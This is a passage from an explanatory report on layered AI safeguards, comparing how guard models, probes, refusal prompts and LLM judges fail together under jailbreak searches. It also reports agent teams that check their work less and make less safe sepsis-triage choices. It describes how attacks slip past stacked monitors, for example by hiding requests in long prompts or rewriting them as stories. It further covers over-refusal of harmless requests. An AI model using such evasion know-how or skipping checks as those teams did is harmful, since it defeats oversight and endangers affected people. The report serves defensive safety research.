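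The other three layers did change the outcome. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts. The refusal prompt and the voting layer don't block prompts, but they change what the model writes. Harmful answers fell from 73.5% with no safeguard to 71% with the refusal prompt alone and 57% with the voting layer alone. The published correlations imply that about 50% of prompts got a harmful answer in both of these tests, compared with 41% if the outcomes were independent. Some of that difference must come from prompts that fail or succeed against the model regardless of which safeguard is added.

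On Llama 2, the anomaly check blocked 295 of the 800 prompts, many of which would otherwise have worked, and its correlation with the unprotected model fell to 0.52. The mid-layer probe, mentioned earlier, blocked 514 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded. These comparisons come from only one round of searches on each model.

### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who has attacked each layer separately can estimate the stack's miss rate in two ways without testing it. One is to multiply the separate rates. The other is to count the requests that got past every layer in the separate tests, which allows for any overlap between them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this overlap with what happened when the attacker tuned prompts to the assembled layers. The results on Vicuna were:

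| Stack | Product of separate rates | Overlap of separate results | Assembled stack | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Mid-layer and early-layer probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Mid-layer probe and refusal prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and voting layer | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

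Both methods underestimated the attacker's success against every stack. Even the overlap, which doesn't assume independence, was seven to ten percentage points too low. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. Where a pair did slightly worse, the difference is within the range of chance. Six layers lowered the attacker's success rate, but only from 65% to 57%.

Most of the product rule's error comes from counting the model's own resistance six times. An attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer, and Vicuna resisted 26% of the tuned attacks without any safeguards, so each of the six layers' rates already includes that resistance. If we count it once and multiply only the reductions that the layers added, the estimated attack success rate rises from 14% to about 64%. The assembled stack did slightly better, at 57%, so the large gap between 14% and 57%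 isn't good evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

The gap between the overlap and the assembled stack needs a different explanation. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interference between the layers. Interference may explain part of the gap, since the assembled layers also refused more harmless requests than their separate results implied. But the likelihood filter and the anomaly check had little opportunity to interact, because both read the original prompt and blocked almost nothing. Their gap was still about as large as that of the other pairs.

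Luck in the search can explain this. If an attacker had unlimited time and the layers didn't interact, the assembled stack could never let through more requests than the overlap contains, because a prompt that passes all the layers also passes each one. But real searches are limited and sometimes miss a prompt that would have worked. A request counts towards the overlap only if every separate search succeeds, while an attack on the assembled stack needs only one successful search.

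Against the unprotected model, one run succeeded on 74% of requests, but two runs both succeeded on only about 67%. If those runs were treated as tests of two different layers, stacking would seem to stop an extra 7% of attacks, even though neither layer existed. This apparent benefit grows with the number of runs. If each request has a fixed chance of success, and those chances follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions) that matches the 74% average and the 0.62 correlation, six runs would all succeed on only about 56%. That 18-point drop is larger than the 10-point gap for the six real layers, so luck could account for the entire gap.

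An attacker can benefit from the same luck by trying again. If the attacker ran the attack twice against the unprotected model, at least one run would succeed on about 81% of requests. A miss rate measured against an adaptive attacker therefore depends on how long the attacker searches, so it is incomplete without the search budget.

Llama 2 gave a similar result at lower rates. Together, the six layers let through 6.3% of requests, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the overlap. The best single layer, the refusal prompt, let through 5.3%, so the other five added no measurable protection. Luck could explain much of the gap here as well, because the search against unprotected Llama 2 succeeded on 14.7% of requests, but only about 6% succeeded in both of two runs.

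When Alotaibi and Ahmed put the guard model back, the seven layers together let through 2.3% of requests on Vicuna, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. On Llama 2, none of the 300 attempts succeeded. These figures are too low to show whether the other six layers added any protection beyond the guard model.

### A different attacker and a different model

All the tuned prompts came from one kind of search, which tried a median of 720 candidates for each request, so these results alone may not justify keeping the guard model and dropping most of the other layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Vicuna with a different kind of automated attack, which tried only 24 candidates for each request.

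This short search usually did worse, as expected with so small a budget. It succeeded on 22% of requests against the unprotected model, compared with 74% for the long search. But the guard model's miss rate rose from 3% with the long search to 19% with the short one, because the short search produced prompts that the guard model classified as harmless. Of the 300 attempts, 55 got past the guard model only with the short search, six only with the long search and three with both. An attacker who used both searches would have got past it in 64 attempts, or 21%.

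Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still stopped 81% of the short search's attempts. But 78% failed even without a safeguard, so most of that figure again comes from the underlying model and the weakness of the search. The refusal prompt, which had been useless against the long search, was now the best layer, with a miss rate of 7%. If a developer had tested with only one of the two attacks, the choice of attack would have determined which of these layers they kept and which they discarded.

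The correlation between layers also changed, even though the layers, the model and the requests stayed the same. For pairs of the six weaker layers, φ ranged from 0.03 to 0.33 under the short search. The conclusion about shared weaknesses still held, because only one of the 15 pairs exceeded the agreement between runs with no safeguards, by 0.03.

| | Vicuna, long search | Vicuna, short search | Llama 2, long search |
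|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no safeguards | 74% | 22% | 15% |
| φ between runs with no safeguards | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Association explained by difficulty | 71% | 48% | 34% |
| Guard model's miss rate | 3% | 19% | 1% |

Changing the model can even reverse a layer's effect. The voting layer assumes that altering a few characters will break a jailbreak, so most of the altered copies will be refused. This held on Vicuna, where the layer lowered the success rate of prompts tuned to it from 74% to 60%. On Llama 2, prompts tuned to the layer succeeded 53% of the time with it in place and 42% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it is also plausible that altering the prompt disrupts the model's refusals more than it disrupts the jailbreak. Most copies would then get an answer, and the vote would favour the attacker.

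The 42% is much higher than the 15% of requests on which the same search succeeded in that round when it aimed directly at unprotected Llama 2. Aiming at the voting layer led the search to prompts that also worked much better against the unprotected model. So even an unprotected model's attack success rate depends on where the attacker searches, and the 15% was well below what this kind of attacker could achieve.

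Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the correlation between safeguard failures depends on the particular combination of stack, attacker and target model, so a figure measured for one combination may not apply to another. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's remark that attackers control the mix of attacks. Changing the model also changes which prompts are worth sending.

They advise treating an estimate from a weak attacker as an upper limit on how diverse the layers are, since a stronger attacker may find failures that the layers share. The caution is sensible, but the estimate isn't a mathematical limit. As the 90/10 example showed, an attacker who sends only the hard attacks can lower the correlation while doing more damage.

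### Small old models and strong safeguards

Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 are far weaker than the models that companies deploy in 2026, and most of the seven layers are simpler than current commercial safeguards. The attacker also had full access to the model, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have. But every attack used a single prompt. A real attacker could spread a request over a long conversation or hide instructions in a document that an agent opens, and the experiment doesn't show how the layers would fail then. It also used only one set of harmful requests and two kinds of search, while a person could switch between many.

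Overlap is also hard to measure when misses are rare, as they were for the guard model. The same difficulty arises before any layer is added if the model itself is good at refusing attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest attacking the unprotected model first to check that enough attacks succeed, and they regard measuring strong safeguards as an open problem. Luo and Han had the same difficulty in their trial runs, where the leading commercial models stopped almost every attack and left little for additional defences to improve.

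Evaluators of current systems often measure the attacker's effort instead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain types of harmful request. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compares four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. Costs across the four models varied more than a hundredfold.

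The effort needed to break a whole system can be measured even when almost every attempt fails, and it accounts for an attacker who keeps trying. But it doesn't show how much each layer contributes. If breaking two layers together takes about as much effort as breaking the stronger one alone, the weaker layer adds little, whatever its miss rate in a separate test. To measure each layer's contribution, a tester would have to repeat the attack with one layer switched off at a time, which for a commercial system requires the developer's cooperation.

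## Which changes make layers fail together less, and what do they cost?

It is easier to measure what one layer contributes when nobody is attacking the stack. Yang grouped the four LLM judges of agents' actions into all four possible stacks of three, then added one more layer to each stack. Yang counted how many of the dangerous actions that got past all three judges were stopped by the new layer.

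### Choosing a layer by what the others miss

Each stack faced the same 560 dangerous actions. If escalating an action to a human counts as a miss, Yang's results imply that the four stacks missed 98 in total. The last column shows how many of those 98 a layer with the same miss rate would catch if it failed independently of the judges.

| Layer added | Miss rate on its own | Caught, of the 98 | Expected if independent |
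|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 84 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 | 87 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 | 85 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 14 |

The rules and a fourth judge miss about the same share of actions on their own, but the rules stopped almost four times as many of the actions that had got past the judges. (An action counts once for each stack that missed it. The 98 come from 41 different actions, and the rules stopped 35 of them.)

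Of the actions that had already got past the judges, the rules missed 12%, the fourth judge missed 78% and the blocklist missed 91%. The fourth judge was competent, but it missed so many because it was too similar to the other judges. The blocklist worked differently from the judges but recognised too little.

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve any stack. Almost all the actions they newly caught came from the set that covers cloud accounts, and all four judges had already caught those. Yang warns against generalising from one package of rules, but one case is enough to show that a layer can improve on its own without improving the stack.

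The advantage of the rules over a fourth judge is less secure than it looks in the table. Most of the judges' misses came from the two sets of actions on which the developers had tuned or patched the rules. Yang also made 12 comparisons between a stack of rules plus a judge and a stack of two judges. The stack with rules did significantly better in all 12 on the second set, but was ahead in only one on the third set, which the rules weren't written for. Counting escalations as catches also narrows the gap, to 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge. With an older set of the judges' verdicts, the fourth judge was slightly ahead, with 22 to the rules' 20.

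A developer can run the same test on attacks like those they expect to face. But a good stack misses few attacks, which leaves little evidence to base a choice on. Yang had only 41 different actions to work with.

### Different mechanisms and different information

Developers of deployed systems have tried combining a probe, which reads the model's activations, with a classifier that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third that size. They set each classifier, and each pair, to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

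The probe paired with the larger text classifier let through the fewest attacks, while pairing the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. All three were trained on similar synthetic data, so the probe seems to have added more because it reads activations instead of text.

A correlation between the two classifiers' scores doesn't show how many attacks got past both. The pair also averages its scores, so a wrong score from one classifier can cancel a correct alarm from the other. Fingerprint systems that merge scores have the same weakness.

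Anthropic built its production system on this pairing. A probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier, and the system then decides by a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three earlier designs:

| Design | Compute (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
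| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 of these against the four designs, so chance could explain much of the difference in these counts. The savings in compute are much clearer, since a probe does thousands of times less computation per word than even a small text classifier.

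Replacing the two classifiers with one exchange classifier removed a layer and halved the refusal rate, with no sign that more attacks got through. The two original classifiers had different information, since one read the prompt and the other read the answer. But attackers could scatter a question across the functions of a computer program and ask for the answer in disguise, so that neither text looked harmful alone. Different information helps only if at least one layer has enough of it to recognise the attack. Such disguises also give attackers less accurate answers. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and 49% with another.

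Google DeepMind has published more detail about which attacks each type of classifier misses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. They compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to act as a judge. The miss rates of Flash and of the probe they selected were:

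| Type of attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreak | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Request built up over a conversation | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Request that another model rewrote as a story | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe did better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, and Flash did better on conversations and stories, which were the hardest types for both. If the two fail independently within each type and the types are equally common, both would miss the same 2.7% of attacks, compared with a product-rule estimate of 1.9%. So some attacks are probably harder for both, even though the mechanisms are very different.

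Kramár and colleagues then combined the two in a cascade. The probe allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, although the error bars are wide. An attack that gets a low score from the probe never reaches Flash, so the cascade saves money by giving up some of the second layer's protection.

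These results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. However, the published false alarm rates come from test sets rather than the deployed system, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. OpenAI uses a similar combination for GPT-6 Astra but ran its published jailbreak tests without it.

Fixed checks differ from a language model even more than a probe does. Ghanem suggests recording which types of fault each fixed check covers. Ghanem also recommends that whoever is responsible for the requirement review the specification for mistakes. For AI safeguards, that would mean reviewing the written definition of harm separately from the classifiers that enforce it.

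### Training data and held-out attacks

Ordinary tests tend to miss the gaps that shared training data leaves, because the test examples usually come from the same collections as the training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts and tested them in two ways. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion rating from the probe than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

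The probe scored 0.996 on test prompts from the same collections as its training data. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the score fell to 0.912. This means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above an attack 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second. The score fell partly because 11 of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Two safeguards trained on the same collections could both learn this shortcut and then both fail on attacks from elsewhere.

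Fomin tried several standard corrections, such as giving some examples more weight in training, and none closed the gap. Holding out data therefore reveals a blind spot, but not necessarily a way to remove it.

To measure how well a classifier detects a new type of attack, a tester also has to keep similar attacks out of the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier on types of jailbreak that were missing from its training data. The classifier detected some of them almost perfectly because the training data still included similar types. Performance fell most on appeals to the model's ethics, the type least like the others.

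Two Gemini probes, one simple and one more complex, shared a blind spot that tests on short prompts would not have revealed. Both were trained only on short prompts, and they missed 14% and 10% of short attacks. When the researchers placed attacks inside very long prompts, the same probes missed 99% and 88%. Those rates add up to 187%, so by the lower bound given at the start, at least 87% of the long attacks must have gotten past both probes.

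Adding long prompts to the training data cut the complex probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues cut the miss rate to 3% with the probe in the table above, a new design trained only on short prompts. A better design can therefore make up for some missing training data, once a test has shown what the data lacks.

The strongest objection to broadening the data is that better coverage of one type of attack can reduce coverage of others. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four models and 12 families of jailbreak. One detector compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. The researchers found this trade-off when they replaced some of the harmful references with examples of a particular attack and reset the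 detector's threshold to block the same share of harmless prompts.

This trade-off is a reason to give layers different specialities instead of training every layer on everything. It is still uncertain whether that would work, because these studies tested detectors one at a time. The direct test would be to keep one type of attack out of every layer's training data and then count how many attacks of that type pass the whole stack.

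### Agents that leave the checking to each other

Unlike classifiers, agents may try less hard when other agents are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

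Teams made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

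The agents in teams less often ran the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed harmful results, or tried to fix them. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. The researchers call the cause diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

This cause of joint failure differs from shared difficulty, because the agents could have found the problem and often did when working alone. A developer who tested each checker separately would therefore overestimate how well they work as a team. An extra layer normally can't let more attacks through, but here it could, because agents may check less when another checker is there.

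Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Group chat helped in part with two of the models. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points |
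| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The lead worked better with some models than others, and only a lead combined with a safety document reliably matched single agents. On the news task, this combination came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, where it remained eight points behind.

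A safety lead makes it more likely that someone checks, but doesn't help the checker recognise problems it would otherwise miss. In these teams, the lead ran on the same model as the other agents and probably had the same blind spots. Relying on one agent also makes its mistakes matter more. Some of the improvement came from caution rather than better checking, and catching more sepsis cases in this task meant paying to treat more patients. The document barely changed how often agents tested the program, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more conservative. The study didn't test the teams under attack, and it used only Claude models.

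### Why diverse layers refuse more harmless requests

Layers that look for different things tend to overlap less in both their misses and their false alarms. Since one false alarm is enough to block a request, making layers more diverse may reduce joint misses but increase refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often safeguards led to refusals of harmless requests, testing Vicuna on 100 that resemble the harmful ones in their benchmark. The model refused 8% of these with no safeguards. With one layer at a time, the share ranged from 8% for the likelihood filter and the anomaly check to 39% for the refusal prompt. Across the seven single-layer tests, 60 different requests were refused at least once, but the full stack refused 83.

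On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the separate tests covered 90% and the stack refused 99.5%. Both sets contain requests that look dangerous, so ordinary users would get fewer refusals. But people who work in security or medicine often ask questions like these.

Overlap in the false alarms reduced the combined refusal rate only a little. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that the seven layers would refuse 81% of the first set if they were independent, but this counts the model's own refusals seven times. Counting them once gives about 68%, not far above the 60% from the separate tests.

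The assembled stack refused more requests than either estimate because the layers changed each other's behaviour. It refused 23 requests that no layer had refused on its own. The refusal prompt and the voting layer both change what the model writes, so together they can produce a refusal that neither would produce alone. Layers that could only block requests, and not rewrite them or add instructions, would avoid this problem.

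False alarm rates can also rise after deployment. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of the detector with reference prompts so that it blocked 5% of a standard collection of harmless instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Testing on real traffic can reveal this problem, but correcting it with a more lenient threshold lets more attacks through. After the researchers reset their thresholds, the detector missed many attacks from some families.

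*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of malicious instructions, identifies another source of false alarms. Changes in format, such as wrapping a harmless prompt in computer-readable data, mainly made detectors flag more harmless text. Agents routinely read text in such formats.

### Adding a layer or improving the best one

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results allow a direct comparison between depth and one strong layer. The attack figures here are for the longer of their two automated searches:

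| Safeguards around Vicuna | Harmful requests answered | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Voting layer | 65% | 20% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| All seven layers | 2.3% | 83% |

Against this attacker, the guard model was far better at stopping attacks than the other six layers combined, and it refused less than a third as many harmless requests. Adding the other six to it more than tripled those refusals, and the resulting drop in successful attacks could be due to chance. The short search got past the guard model 19% of the time, which is a reason to look for a second layer that catches those particular prompts rather than add all six.

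Improving the best layer doesn't always reduce overall errors either, because a stricter threshold alone lowers misses but raises false alarms. This appears to happen in Yang's data, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed far fewer dangerous actions than Sonnet 5 but blocked 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The two tests presented the actions differently, so the gap may not come only from the models. Anthropic makes such comparisons fairer by setting every classifier and pair of classifiers to the same refusal rate.

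The kind of attack matters too. The earlier layer misses 2% of easy attacks and 60% of hard ones. The developer could add a second layer built by the same process, or improve the first so that it misses only 30% of hard attacks. In this example, each layer blocks 1% of harmless requests, with or without the improvement.

| Option | Misses in the 90/10 mix | Misses if all attacks are hard | Harmless requests blocked |
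|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 7.8% | 60% | 1% |
| Add a second layer | 3.6% | 36% | 1% to 2% |
| Improve the original layer | 4.8% | 30% | 1% |

The second layer looks better in a test on the usual mix of attacks, but the improved layer does better against an attacker who sends only hard ones. The improved layer also probably blocks fewer harmless requests.
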